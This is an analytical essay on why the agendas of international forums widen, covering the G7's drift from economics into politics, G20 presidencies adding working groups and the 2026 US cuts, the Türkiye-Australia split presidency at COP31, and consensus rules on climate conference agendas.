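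The G20 is at the other extreme. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, its leaders designated it "the premier forum for our international economic cooperation". The phrase states the group's rank and field of work but no problem to solve. Only the word "economic" limits its scope, and only loosely, since agriculture, health and energy all have economic sides. The G7's founding sentence lies somewhere between the two. It names three measurable problems, but the declaration it appears in is not binding.

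The climate agenda began as the narrowest of the three, but the number of subjects on it roughly doubled in 25 years despite the treaty's tightly worded objective. Much of that growth came from carrying out the mandate itself, because Article 4 of the treaty contains promises about finance, technology and climate adaptation, and obliges governments to consider countries that depend on selling oil. Negotiators attached this long list of duties to one narrow objective, presumably because many governments would not have signed the objective alone.

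Article 2 has done better at keeping its subject from being displaced. No conference president can drop emissions or hand the subject to the finance ministers permanently, and governments carried the objective over into the Paris Agreement of 2015. Critics can also judge the conferences against a number. The wording is not the only reason, since the conferences also have a secretariat, a duty to meet and rules that return unfinished items to the agenda, and the G7 has none of these. The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the wording, but they do count against the simple claim that a precise purpose keeps new subjects out.

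Events around the Rambouillet summit suggest that a tighter mandate could have ended the G7 early or kept it from forming. Giscard originally wanted the summit to focus narrowly on a return to fixed exchange rates. Had the other leaders accepted that as its sole purpose, the mandate would have lapsed within two months, because in January 1976 the IMF's members agreed in Jamaica to make floating rates legitimate. More probably, the other leaders would have declined to attend.

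The four larger powers were already discussing politics separately, at Helsinki, in Puerto Rico, in London and at Guadeloupe. If a clause had confined the summits to economics, they would probably have gone on doing so without Japan, Italy and Canada. A founding text can affect where leaders discuss a subject and who takes part, but it won't stop them from discussing it if they want to.

### The case for the wider G7

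Defenders of the wider agenda can point first to Williamsburg, where Japan joined the other six in discussing security at a time when Soviet missiles threatened Asia as well as Europe. Their best example is the end of the Cold War. Bayne and Putnam point out that nobody at the 1988 Toronto summit would have forecast the collapse of Soviet power in Eastern Europe. A year later, in Paris, the G7 leaders set up a wider group of 24 countries to coordinate help for the new democracies there. They invited Mikhail Gorbachev to meet them in 1991, and his successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, in 1992 and 1993, to discuss aid in return for reform.

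This was still economic work. Turning a planned economy into a market one was a huge economic task with a political purpose, and the seven controlled much of the money. It also fits the founding declaration, in which the leaders had tied their prosperity to the fate of democratic societies everywhere. The disappearance of a superpower is the strongest kind of evidence from outside the summit series that the agenda changed through adaptation.

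The defence is weaker elsewhere. Bayne and Putnam credit the Tokyo statement with discouraging terrorist organizations and isolating the states that sheltered them, but they don't show that fewer attacks followed, and those states were under many other pressures. The statements on drugs and AIDS may have done some good, but they still count as drift because they had nothing to do with the problems of 1975.

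The summits also became less effective on trade as their agenda widened. The Rambouillet leaders had set 1977 as the goal for completing the world trade talks then under way. When progress was slow, the leaders at Bonn summoned their negotiators from Geneva and pressed them to move faster, and the talks ended in 1979. The next round was due to finish in December 1990. At Houston that year the leaders agreed a compromise on farm trade that fell apart, and in London in 1991 they promised to finish by the end of the year and failed again. The political agenda may not explain these failures. Bayne and Putnam suggest that without a common enemy the seven no longer felt bound to contain their economic quarrels. The new talks were also wider and involved more countries. Still, by the early 1990s the leaders were complaining of too many subjects and ever longer communiqués.

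Russia's arrival completed the summit's shift from economics to politics. Yeltsin took part as an equal in the political half of the summit from 1994, and at Denver in 1997 he joined in nearly everything except a short session on finance and the world economy, which the seven kept for themselves. Economic policy had become the side meeting, as politics had been in 1976. The G7's finance ministers, rather than its leaders, went on to launch the G20.

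## Giving one country the chair each year: the G20

The leaders of the G20 first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, to stop a financial crisis from getting worse. By 2025 their officials were running 21 working groups, including one on tourism and one on culture. The agenda widened one presidency at a time, without any summit deciding on its full breadth, in large part because a different country takes the chair each year and sets the priorities.

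### What the chair controls

A G20 presidency's most visible power is choosing the year's themes. Its officials also write the first drafts of the texts that ministers and leaders will sign, and they decide which outsiders to invite. They can set up a task force for their own term, or a working group that later hosts will inherit. In 2025, South Africa set up three task forces, on food security, on artificial intelligence and data, and on the broad subject of "Inclusive Economic Growth, Industrialisation, Employment and Reduced Inequality".

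In his article *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg compared the European Union, the world trade talks and United Nations environmental conferences to explain why governments give one of their own so much control. Without a chair, everyone is free to propose subjects, and the agenda gets too crowded or changes too often for the parties to settle anything. Each government hides the least it would accept, so the parties can miss a deal that would have suited them all. The group also has nobody to speak for it to outsiders. Governments therefore ask a chair to manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group.

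Doing these jobs gives the chair two advantages. It learns what each government would actually accept, because governments confide in a broker, and it controls the timetable, the order of business and the draft text. Tallberg found that chairs use these advantages both to help the group agree and to move the result toward what their own country wants. In an earlier article on the presidency of the EU's Council (2003), Tallberg described how a chair can shape an agenda by adding a subject, changing the weight of those already there, or keeping one off.

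The other governments limit the chair mainly through consensus, since any of them can block a text. This tends to keep out subjects that divide members, but it does little to stop the agenda from widening. A government that will fight over a paragraph on sanctions or coal has no reason to use up goodwill opposing a working group on tourism.

Rotation gives each host a motive to add something to the agenda. With 19 countries taking turns, a government gets the chair about once in two decades, so it has a single year to introduce something it will be remembered for. Tallberg argued that rotation shares out the gains over time, since governments accept another country's turn knowing that theirs will come. This is fair to the members, but each turn can leave the agenda a little longer.

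### From one crisis to 21 working groups

The G20's agenda has kept growing because hosts find it easier to add themes than to drop them. Adding a theme is easy and earns the host some credit. Dropping one that the previous host introduced implies that its year's work was not worth continuing, and that country can still hold up the new host's communiqué. Each host also wants its own theme to survive when the chair moves on, which gives it a reason to keep the themes it inherits.

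Suppose, hypothetically, that every host sets up two working groups and closes one. Over the 17 years from 2008 to 2025, the G20 would gain 17 groups, though no host added more than two. It would gain 34 if hosts closed none, and the total would not change if each closed as many as it opened.

It is easier to document that new hosts keep existing groups than to establish why. Politeness toward the previous host is an inference, since diplomats don't announce that they kept a group to avoid giving offence. Officials who run a group also have their own reasons to keep it going.

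The early summits focused on the financial crisis. In Washington the leaders agreed on a plan to reform financial regulation and promised not to raise new trade barriers. In London in April 2009 they announced $5 trillion of stimulus. That year they also set up the Financial Stability Board, a standing body of financial authorities, and adopted a "Framework for Strong, Sustainable and Balanced Growth", under which members would check whether their national policies were compatible.

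After that, the list grew host by host. China started a task force on the digital economy in 2016. Germany set up the health working group in 2017, and Argentina split an education group off from the employment group in 2018. Saudi Arabia added tourism in 2020. In 2021 Italy added culture and turned two looser bodies from China's year, on the digital economy and green finance, into full working groups. India added disaster risk reduction in 2023, and Brazil added research and innovation in 2024, building on a gathering that Indonesia first convened in 2022. A temporary body can therefore lengthen the list too, if a later host makes it permanent.

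Tourism is the clearest case of a subject that stayed on the agenda after the reason for adding it had passed. The leaders created the tourism group when the pandemic had stopped most international travel, and guidelines for safe travel were among its first products. After travel recovered, the group moved on to sustainability, innovation and small businesses. The leaders' declarations of 2022 and 2024 mention no results from it, but it was still on the G20's list of groups in 2025.

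The number of participants grew in the same way. In Seoul in 2010, members agreed to invite no more than five guest countries, at least two of them African. South Africa had nine guest countries in 2025. The outside bodies that advise the G20, called engagement groups, now represent supreme courts, state auditors and people concerned with the ocean, as well as business, trade unions and think tanks. When the South African G20 Presidency asked members which groups' contributions they valued most, 95% named the business group and 5% named the supreme courts' group.

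Romero and Patrick (2025), in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, counted 22 working groups by South Africa's year in the chair, against 21 in the presidency's own review. The agenda widened by either count. Health, education, tourism and culture each stayed on it beyond the presidency that introduced them and the one after. The founding subject probably also lost some of the leaders' time. Most sherpas complained that the growing number of guest countries made sessions longer and left members less time to talk to one another.

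### What the members think of the result

At their 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders asked for an assessment, which South Africa carried out as the G20@20 Review, named for the 20 leaders' summits since 2008. Officials ran the electronic survey of members between 9 May and 16 June 2025, and seven of the nine guest countries also answered it. The sherpas discussed the same questions at Sun City, in South Africa, on 27 June, and a panel of experts nominated by governments, several of them former sherpas, wrote its own report. The finance ministers' side of the G20 ran a parallel review.

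Of the 20 members that answered, 15 (75%) said the G20's effectiveness had declined, blaming geopolitical tensions, an overly broad agenda and too little continuity from year to year. Three said it had increased. Among the seven guests, only three saw a decline.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the wide agenda. When asked what stops members from carrying out their commitments, 85% of respondents gave geopolitical tensions one of the two highest scores. In 2020 the G20 again had one overwhelming subject, the pandemic, as it had with the financial crisis in 2008. Yet only 55% of members rated its ability to mobilize joint action in the pandemic as good or excellent, compared with 95% for the financial crisis. Relations among the large powers had worsened in the meantime, and a shorter agenda would not have repaired them.

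Members also rated the G20's work subject by subject. Three of the five possible answers are favourable ("somewhat effective", "overall effective but renewed commitment required" and "very effective"), so the table gives the share of members who chose one of the top two answers and the share who chose one of the bottom two.

| Subject | How it entered the leaders' agenda | Top two ratings | Bottom two ratings |
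|---|---|---|---|
| Financial system and regulation | First summit, 2008 | 85% | 5% |
| Macroeconomic policy | First summit, 2008 | 75% | 0% |
| International tax | London summit, 2009 | 75% | 5% |
| Development | Seoul summit, 2010 | 65% | 10% |
| Health | Ebola epidemic, 2014; German working group, 2017 | 50% | 10% |
| Digital economy and innovation | Turkish summit, 2015; Chinese task force, 2016 | 35% | 5% |
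| Education | Argentine working group, 2018 | 30% | 35% |
| Trade and investment | First summit, 2008 | 25% | 30% |
| Culture and tourism | Saudi and Italian working groups, 2020 and 2021 | 25% | 40% |
| Energy, climate and environment | Pittsburgh summit, 2009 | 20% | 20% |
| Disaster risk reduction | Indian working group, 2023 | 20% | 20% |

Financial subjects score highest, while culture, tourism and disaster risk reduction score near the bottom. A subject's age doesn't fully explain its score. Trade has been on the agenda since 2008 and is part of economic cooperation by any definition, yet it scores no better than culture and tourism. Members have competing interests in trade and climate, so low scores on those subjects may reflect disagreement. Few governments disagree about tourism, so the likelier explanation for its low score is that leaders had nothing to add.

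Nearly all members complained about the structure, and 80 percent were dissatisfied with the number of working groups in the sherpa track. One member described the increase as "inflationary inertia". Most wanted to merge or pause some groups and refocus on the core mandate of "Strong, Sustainable, Balanced, and Inclusive Growth".

That mandate excludes little. The 2009 framework called for "strong, sustainable and balanced" growth, and "inclusive" was added later, so the phrase that members want to return to has itself grown. Members most often said that the G20 still adds value in macroeconomic and financial policy, tax, development, food security, health, trade, the digital economy, energy and climate, employment, and anti-corruption. That is most of the existing agenda. Sherpas and the experts consistently suggested dropping tourism, culture and disaster risk reduction. Dropping those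 three groups would leave 18.

The expert panel suggested a better way to stop the growth. Each working group would lapse after about three years unless members decided they still needed it. At present a host has to close a group, which may offend a partner. The panel also discussed keeping a broad list of possible groups from which each presidency would activate only a few. However, it wanted any decision to pause a group to require full consultation and consensus, which would let the government that founded the group veto the pause.

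### The finance track

The finance track is nine years older than the leaders' summits and has widened much less than the sherpa track. It has six working groups, compared with 15 in the sherpa track, and only 15% of members were dissatisfied with the number. In the separate finance review, around four in ten respondents disagreed that the sherpa track was important to progress on their agenda, and very few agreed.

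Tax is one subject on which the G20 made progress while the chair kept changing. At the London summit of 2009, the leaders agreed to act against tax havens and end bank secrecy. Under Russia in 2013, members took up a model for tax authorities to exchange information automatically, and in Brisbane in 2014 the leaders endorsed the common standard for these exchanges. Every leaders' declaration since 2010 has mentioned tax transparency. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries with a large permanent staff, helped by doing much of the technical work. Members also told the finance review that co-chairs made it easier for the working groups to carry work over several years.

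The finance track also took on new subjects, including access to banking for poor people, green finance and, with the health ministers, money for dealing with pandemics. But these are still questions about money, which finance ministries can answer.

The G20's results also weakened when it kept to macroeconomic policy. Asked which macroeconomic initiatives had best achieved their goals, three-quarters of members chose the 2008 promise of closer cooperation and 55% chose the 2009 stimulus. No later plan, from Russia's in 2013 to Argentina's in 2018, got more than 25%. One member said governments had less reason to coordinate once the economy improved. If that is right, the G20 became less effective partly because the crisis ended, and a host with no emergency to manage will look for other things to do.

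### The case for the wider agenda

Some members warned against a shorter list, arguing that the G20's wider agenda and its contacts with non-members had strengthened its legitimacy, and that narrowing the agenda could weaken that legitimacy and the group's ability to respond to new problems. The argument is persuasive because the G20 chose its own members. Most of the world's governments have no seat but must live with the financial rules and debt terms that the G20 promotes, and they are more likely to accept a group that also deals with their problems. Four of the seven guests who answered the survey thought the G20's representation needed improvement, compared with a quarter of the members.

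Romero and Patrick make a case for the presidencies of Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, which held the chair from 2022 to 2025. The G20 had never had more than two emerging economies chair it in a row. In their account, the four hosts brought in concerns that the group had long sidelined. They put debt and reform of the international lenders at the centre of the agenda, and they treated climate change as a development problem as well as an emissions problem. India secured a permanent seat for the African Union, and Brazil launched a global alliance against hunger and poverty. The four also had much in common, which gave the work more continuity than the rules alone would have.

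The survey partly supports them. In it, 85% of members named the reform of the development banks in 2023 and 2024, under India and Brazil, among the most effective initiatives, the same share that named the creation of the Financial Stability Board. The reform is also close to the founding agenda, since the G20 grew out of the Asian crisis and was concerned from the beginning with the cost of borrowing for emerging economies. On debt and lending, the four presidencies corrected an agenda that the rich countries' banking crisis had tilted away from these concerns. This defence doesn't work for research and innovation or disaster risk reduction, which the G20 also took up in these years.

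Health is harder to judge. Germany seems to have shown foresight in setting up a health working group three years before the pandemic began. In 2022, under Indonesia, the leaders launched the Pandemic Fund, with $1.4 billion in first pledges to help poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. But the G20's main response in 2020 was the leaders' emergency summit and the finance ministers' action plan, and both could have happened without a health group.

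The strongest objection to the wider G20 concerns both its size and its subjects. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that small groups of states work because they are exclusive, and that each new member adds interests that diverge from the rest. The article also blames the annual calendar, which puts pressure on hosts to "manufacture expansive agendas simply to justify the spotlight". It recommends a summit every two years, with two or three subjects for each presidency. Meeting less often would give working groups more time to finish their work, but each country would wait 38 years for its turn instead of 19, which might make hosts even keener to leave a mark.

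### The 2026 presidency makes the cuts

The United States took the chair in December 2025, a month after boycotting the Johannesburg summit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called South Africa's themes "anti-American" and a code for diversity policy and climate change. The new presidency promised to return the G20 to its core mission of economic growth. Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* points out that France, as G7 chair, also promised a return to original purpose that year. Each host interpreted its group's founding purpose for itself, France as cooperation and dialogue and the United States in narrow economic terms.

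According to Romero and Patrick, the Americans removed all earlier documents from the G20's website on the day they took it over, leaving a single page with a logo and a photograph of President Donald Trump. They then built the year around four working groups, on regulation, energy, technology and trade, whereas South Africa's sherpa track had 15. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the journalist Igor Patrick (2026) cited two unnamed delegates who said the Americans had pressed the others to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender at the sherpas' drafting session in Washington at the end of June.

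The same delegates said that the Americans wanted to confine the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". If they described it accurately, the agenda may be shorter, but it is not simply that of 2008, because the first three subjects are not economic cooperation in any ordinary sense. The chair was using all the powers that Tallberg described, by adding subjects, changing their weight and keeping some off the list.

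The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* had proposed a stricter return to the G20's founding agenda. It recommended putting most of the work in the finance track, under the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, with the leaders' summit as a "symbolic capstone". This would have built on the part of the G20 that members rate most highly.

The ministerial meetings are the best evidence so far of what the cuts achieved, and there were more of them than the original plans for a lean year suggested. Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, published in November 2026, finds the clearest progress in energy. Ministers meeting in Houston in September reached consensus on household access to energy, faster regulation for infrastructure, water supplies and critical minerals. The innovation ministers agreed on a set of principles for emerging technologies. Members had rated energy and climate among the lowest subjects,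 so agreement there is a gain. Agreement was probably easier because the United States left out the move away from fossil fuels, the part of the subject that members disagree about.

Talks on the core economic subjects went less well. The finance ministers' September meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, produced a chair's statement that records China's objections to several paragraphs, including those on global economic risks and imbalances. Trade ministers condemned the use of food as a weapon through coercive trade measures but failed to agree on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. According to the Lowy Institute article, a shorter agenda does not remove the underlying conflicts. The results fit the members' own view that geopolitics was the main obstacle, and they suggest that a narrower focus alone will not make the G20 work as it did in 2008.

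The guest list drew the sharpest criticism. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reports that the heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are among those not invited to Miami. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has attended every leaders' summit since taking office in 2019. Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) describes the decision as part of an American effort to streamline an agenda that Washington considers unwieldy. The administration says the two lenders have themselves drifted from economic stability and development into projects such as climate change, according to Geo News' *US not inviting IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026).

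Even so, a host returning to the founding agenda had reasons to keep them. G20 leaders turned to the IMF in their first declaration, in 2008. Nearly all members told the G20@20 Review that the IMF, the World Bank and the UN should stay in the process, and 75% thought international organizations had been effective at monitoring commitments. A commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), argues that leaders discussing debt or economic stability without the IMF and the World Bank will lack both authoritative data and the means to carry out what they agree. How much that matters in Miami depends on whether the leaders discuss debt.

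Rubio said on 2 December that he expected 34 countries at the summit, including 12 to 14 observers. The observers alone would be more than twice the number of guest countries that members had agreed on in Seoul. The presidency has cut the officials who carry knowledge from one year to the next but kept a long guest list.

South Africa, a member, will also be missing. Trump announced in November 2025 that it would not be invited, citing a dispute over the handover of the chair and the country's alleged mistreatment of white Afrikaners, a claim that Romero and Patrick call discredited. Poland is to attend in its place. President Cyril Ramaphosa replied that South Africa remained a full member. Earlier hosts had used their control of invitations to add guests, and analysts worry more about its use to exclude a member than about the shorter agenda. Romero and Patrick expect retaliation if excluding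 members becomes normal, because an excluded country will one day host the summit or have an ally that does.

This year has also tested the tendency of groups to accumulate from one presidency to the next. The American presidency dropped most of its predecessors' groups without the consensus that the expert panel had wanted. No rule required a host to keep them. Earlier hosts had done so out of custom, and perhaps to stay on good terms with the previous host, which Washington did not wish to do. The next host can also reverse the cuts without consensus. Britain takes the chair next and plans to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Debt and international finance are likely to be among its priorities. South Africa has indicated that it will wait for the British year.

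## Sharing the chair between countries

When one country chairs alone, the agenda can grow one year and shrink sharply the next, as has happened in the G20. One remedy is to share the chair, which governments do in three ways. In a troika, the past, present and next presidencies work together. In a split presidency, one country hosts while another runs the negotiations. A conference can also put two people from different countries in charge of a single subject. Sharing might keep the agenda steadier, because no government could remake it alone, but it might also give the summits two sets of priorities.

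### The troika

A troika is meant to stop each presidency from starting afresh, and G20 members say they want that. In the South African G20 Presidency's 2025 review, a majority supported fewer priorities for each presidency and better follow-through on work that lasts several years. Some members proposed that the three troika countries agree on high-level objectives for their three years. Many members replied that any bigger role for the troika should respect each presidency's right to set its own agenda. Some governments probably hold both views, wanting other presidencies to continue existing work but wanting to choose the agenda freely when they hold the chair.

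The review recommended keeping the troika and strengthening its coordination of longer-term priorities, but this would not give the three countries the power to bind one another, and none of them has much reason to ask for it. The past presidency has had its turn and can offer little except advice. The next one takes the chair within months, and any limit it helps place on the present chair could later apply to itself. One country also leaves the troika each year, so its replacement would have to accept objectives it had no part in setting.

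A troika also depends on its members being willing to deal with one another. In 2026 the three members should have been South Africa, the United States and Britain, but the United States did not invite South Africa to the summit. The memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends that three successive hosts plan the agenda together, but would still leave each host the final say over what its own summit produces.

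At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments asked a troika made up of the presidencies of that conference and the next two (the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Brazil) to encourage stronger national plans for cutting emissions. The troika could only urge governments to act, since each writes its own plan. The plans were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the deadline, including the Emirates and Brazil but not Azerbaijan. Many more plans arrived later that year, but it is hard to tell whether the troika had anything to do with them.

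Later presidencies have continued this practice. According to *This year's climate talks saw real progress*, governments at COP30 in 2025 launched a "Global Implementation Accelerator" to speed up climate action, led by Brazil and the two countries that would run COP31, Türkiye and Australia. Former conference presidents from Brazil and Azerbaijan joined the first official planning meeting for COP31 in Istanbul, according to the Australian climate department's announcement, *Australia, Türkiye and UN hold first official meeting to progress COP31* (DCCEEW, 2026). Their attendance shows that the past presidencies were still involved, but it is weak evidence that they influenced anything.

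### Two chairs for one subject

At the climate conferences, two co-facilitators usually lead the talks on each agenda item. Carbon Brief's *Who are the ‘co-facs’ overseeing the negotiations at COP31?* (2026) explains that they gather proposals from countries and blocs and turn them into draft texts. One co-facilitator comes from a richer country and the other from a poorer one, and nearly all are civil servants. Ministers also work in pairs, mostly in the second week.

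The balance probably matters most on money, where rich and poor countries have been on opposite sides since the treaty began. Either side would distrust a draft by the other's official, but each member of a pair can defend a joint draft to their own camp. Co-facilitators have little opportunity to widen the agenda because others have already chosen their subject, though they can affect how much weight each part of it gets.

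In the G20's finance track, the co-chairs of a working group can stay on when the presidency changes. India has co-chaired the group on growth policy through several presidencies with a richer partner, first Canada and later Britain. This is the best evidence that sharing a chair keeps the work steady, and it fits what members told the finance review, though the OECD's staff also contributed.

There is less evidence on the climate pairs. Leo Hickman of Carbon Brief has kept a spreadsheet of their names since 2022, compiled from daily conference reports, because nobody else seemed to be collecting them in one place. A list of names isn't enough to tell whether two chairs make more progress than one.

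### How Türkiye and Australia came to share COP31

A mostly European regional group that includes Australia and Türkiye was due to provide the host for the 2026 climate conference, and both countries wanted it. Anthony Albanese, now Australia's prime minister, had announced the idea of an Australian conference in December 2021, while in opposition, according to a Lowy Institute article. His government planned to host with its Pacific island neighbours. The New Arab's *Australia and Turkey reach hosting deal over climate summit* (2025) reports that a large majority of the group supported Australia. But the group needed consensus, so Türkiye could block Australia by keeping its own bid open.

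Without an agreed host, the conference would have gone to Bonn. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister, said this would mean a year with no president and no plan, according to RenewEconomy's *Australia fails in bid to host COP31 but Bowen will be president*. During COP30, Australia withdrew its bid to hold the talks in Adelaide, as Carbon Pulse's *COP30* reported, and the two governments negotiated how to divide the presidency. The regional group endorsed the split unanimously. Its purpose was to end a deadlock over the venue, and neither government had proposed it as a better way to run a conference.

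The official text, UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025), gives each country a list of powers.

| | Türkiye | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Title | President of COP31, elected by the parties | "President of Negotiations", and a vice-president of the conference |
| Meetings | The conference and the world leaders' summit, in Antalya | A preparatory meeting in the Pacific, with an agenda set jointly with the island countries |
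| Subjects | The action agenda, meaning voluntary initiatives outside the negotiated texts | The negotiations, including consultations throughout the year and all draft texts |
| Appointments | The UN's "high-level climate champion" | The co-facilitators, including ministers |

Australia had "exclusive authority" over the negotiations, but only because the Turkish president delegated it. If the two countries disagreed, they would consult "until the difference is resolved to mutual satisfaction". The text includes no deadline or tiebreaker. When the deal was announced, the climate researcher Arthur Wyns warned in SBS News' *The two words missing from the world's most important climate conference agreement* that it could be a "diplomatic trainwreck in the making", because Türkiye would still preside at the end.

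Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, saw the arrangement as an extension of the UN's long practice of using co-chairs, citing COP30, where André Corrêa do Lago was president and Ana Toni was executive director. But both were Brazilians working for one government, which could settle any dispute between them. Fiji and Chile had presided over conferences held abroad, but neither shared the presidency.

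The Australian government presented the result as a success. Albanese, Wong and Bowen promised Australia and the Pacific "unprecedented influence" over the talks in *COP to be hosted by Türkiye with Australia leading negotiations*. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, was more restrained, calling the result much better than having nothing at all.

### Two weeks in Antalya

COP31 opened on 9 November 2026. Bowen wanted to publish a draft cover decision early because some presidencies had produced theirs only in the final days. His team collected 45 submissions on behalf of more than 160 countries, worked through over 500 pages of them in a weekend, and issued a first draft on Monday 16 November. Bowen told reporters that it contained things Australia and the Pacific, "as well as Türkiye", had fought for (UNFCCC, *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations*,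 2026).

The first draft also called for accelerated action to phase out fossil fuels. The second, three days later, did not mention fossil fuels. *History*, an account by the campaign group Power Shift Africa, attributes the change to relentless lobbying by Saudi Arabia and other Arab states. After that, many delegations saw only fragments of text, or nothing, according to Heath, Karp and colleagues' Politico article *How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment* (2026). The presidency shuttled between delegations instead of bringing them together. The next full version appeared shortly after midnight on Sunday, more than a day after the conference was due to end.

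Türkiye had championed the final text's target of raising electricity's share of global energy use to 35% by 2035, but the text did not require the electricity to be clean. It included a goal for capturing carbon dioxide, which critics thought might extend the use of fossil fuels, but no specific goal for climate adaptation finance. At least 32 countries, including the EU's members and the UK, rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

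The accounts differ on who was in the chair when the pact failed. Power Shift Africa says Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, announced that there was no consensus. Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026) says a vice-president from Azerbaijan did. Carbon Brief is more likely to be right, since its reporter was writing within an hour of the announcement. Neither account places Bowen, who had exclusive authority over the negotiations, in the chair.

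Governments adopted, among other decisions, one on help for workers affected by the move to clean energy. They made less progress on emissions, the founding subject. According to Chatterjee and Kung, two of the three unfinished items that went on to the next session concerned emissions: a work programme on cutting them and guidance for national climate plans. Türkiye had more success outside the negotiations, where about 80 countries individually signed up to the 35% target.

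### How much the split had to do with it

Participants criticized the arrangement harshly, but few put their names to the criticism. Heath and colleagues wrote that delegates could agree that a dual presidency doesn't work, but quoted no one saying so. Power Shift Africa reports that veteran observers thought the joint leadership lacked unified authority and left competing drafts unresolved. But it adds that the presidency partly managed these problems and that the substance of the talks was the greater difficulty.

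Most of the specific complaints were about how Australia handled the drafts, and a country chairing alone could have made the same mistakes. Some critics contradicted one another. Negotiators complained that the final text came too late, while an editorial in *The Hindu*, quoted by Carbon Brief, criticized the leadership for pushing a cover text so early. *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (Menon and Jackson, 2026) reports that Australia's opposition leader called for Bowen's resignation, which is a routine demand from an opposition.

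The bargaining over electrification is the best evidence that splitting the chair did harm. Heath and colleagues report that Türkiye was willing to trade other items for its 35% target, and that some negotiators believed the target had become linked to the language on carbon capture. If so, Türkiye's priority as host affected a text that was supposed to be Australia's responsibility. But the negotiators are unnamed, hosts that chair alone also promote their own projects, and the target may not have divided the two countries. Richard Denniss, who runs an Australian think tank, accused Bowen's government of using electrification to distract from fossil fuels.

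Many delegates gave reasons for the failure that were unrelated to the chair. In The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), Jen Iris Allan, co-author of the study of climate agendas, describes a closing session at which everyone already knew the pact would fail and delegations competed to explain why. The EU, Panama and some island states blamed the omission of fossil fuels, while the African Group and much of the developing world blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised. Chatterjee and Kung, whose organization is close to the African Group's side, say the EU threatened to walk out over fossil fuels while many developing countries were ready to accept a text they disliked.

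Brazil chaired COP30 alone the previous year. More than 80 countries backed a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels there, but opposition from Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others kept it out of the final texts. Governments accepted that result, whereas in Antalya the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that no deal was better than a bad one. Denmark also chaired alone in Copenhagen in 2009, and that conference failed to adopt an overarching agreement too. A single chair would therefore have faced the same dispute in 2026 and might well have lost the pact anyway.

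One conference in a bad year can't show whether split presidencies work. Türkiye and Australia avoided a year without a president, and the Pacific got a preparatory meeting it would not otherwise have had. But the arrangement did nothing visible to protect the founding subject, and it brought a second country's priorities into the main text. COP32 should provide better evidence because Ethiopia will chair it alone, with the same unfinished work on emissions and probably the same quarrel over fossil fuels. If Ethiopia also fails to get a cover decision, the split will seem less likely to have caused the failure at COP31.

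## Deciding what goes on the agenda: the climate conferences

The presidency of a climate conference has much less freedom to set the agenda than a G20 presidency, which can choose its themes and drop its predecessor's working groups. Most of the conference agenda comes from earlier conferences, and the rest needs the consent of every government present. Türkiye and Australia bargained over who would run the talks in 2026, but neither could have removed an agenda item if even one country wanted to keep it.

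### Two routes onto the agenda

Some items go on the agenda without anyone having to request them, because a treaty article or a decision of an earlier conference requires governments to take them up. Allan and Bhandary, who built the database of climate agendas, give the Paris Agreement as an example. The 2015 decision that adopted it listed the matters governments still had to settle, and that list became most of the agenda of the temporary body that worked out the details.

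Any government can also propose an item. Under the draft rules of procedure that UNFCCC printed in 1996, it sends the proposal to the secretariat, which puts it on the provisional agenda. The secretariat sends out this agenda at least six weeks before the session and puts later proposals on a supplementary list. No other government can stop a proposal until the opening day, when the conference has to adopt the agenda and governments can add, delete, defer or amend items. Under Rule 13 they may add only matters they consider "urgent and important", but in practice the test is whether anyone objects.

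One paragraph of Rule 42, the draft voting rule, would have let a simple majority decide matters of procedure, which presumably include the agenda. But governments have never adopted Rule 42, so adopting an agenda takes consensus, like everything else.

Two requests from developing countries had opposite results. In 2005 Costa Rica and Papua New Guinea asked for an agenda item on reducing emissions from deforestation. Nobody blocked it, and by 2019 the subject had appeared on agendas 25 times. In 2011 India asked for an item on intellectual property, arguing that patents and similar rights were keeping clean technology out of developing countries. Governments negotiated over the request at length without agreeing. Bhandary notes in *Seizing the COPportunity* that the conference therefore could not formally discuss the subject.

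Both proposals were plausibly connected with emissions, so they probably fared differently because of what each discussion put at risk. Countries could discuss forests without committing to anything, and those with large forests could hope for money. Discussing patents threatened companies in the countries that own most of them, and those countries could keep the subject off the agenda by withholding their consent.

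### Why old items stay

Deleting an agenda item takes consensus, just as adding one does, so old subjects are hard to remove. Article 4 of the treaty required governments to review by the end of 1998 whether the developed countries' commitments were adequate. They kept postponing the review, and the rules automatically return an unfinished item to the next agenda, as the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, explained. The review was on UNFCCC's agenda for COP31 in 2026, still "held in abeyance", 28 years after the deadline.

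According to Carbon Brief, governments always ignore two long-standing proposals to amend the treaty. Russia made one of them. The Third World Network reports that at the Paris conference in 2015, China urged Russia to withdraw it, while the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia saw merit in it and preferred to wait. Papua New Guinea and Mexico made the other, which would let governments vote when consensus fails.

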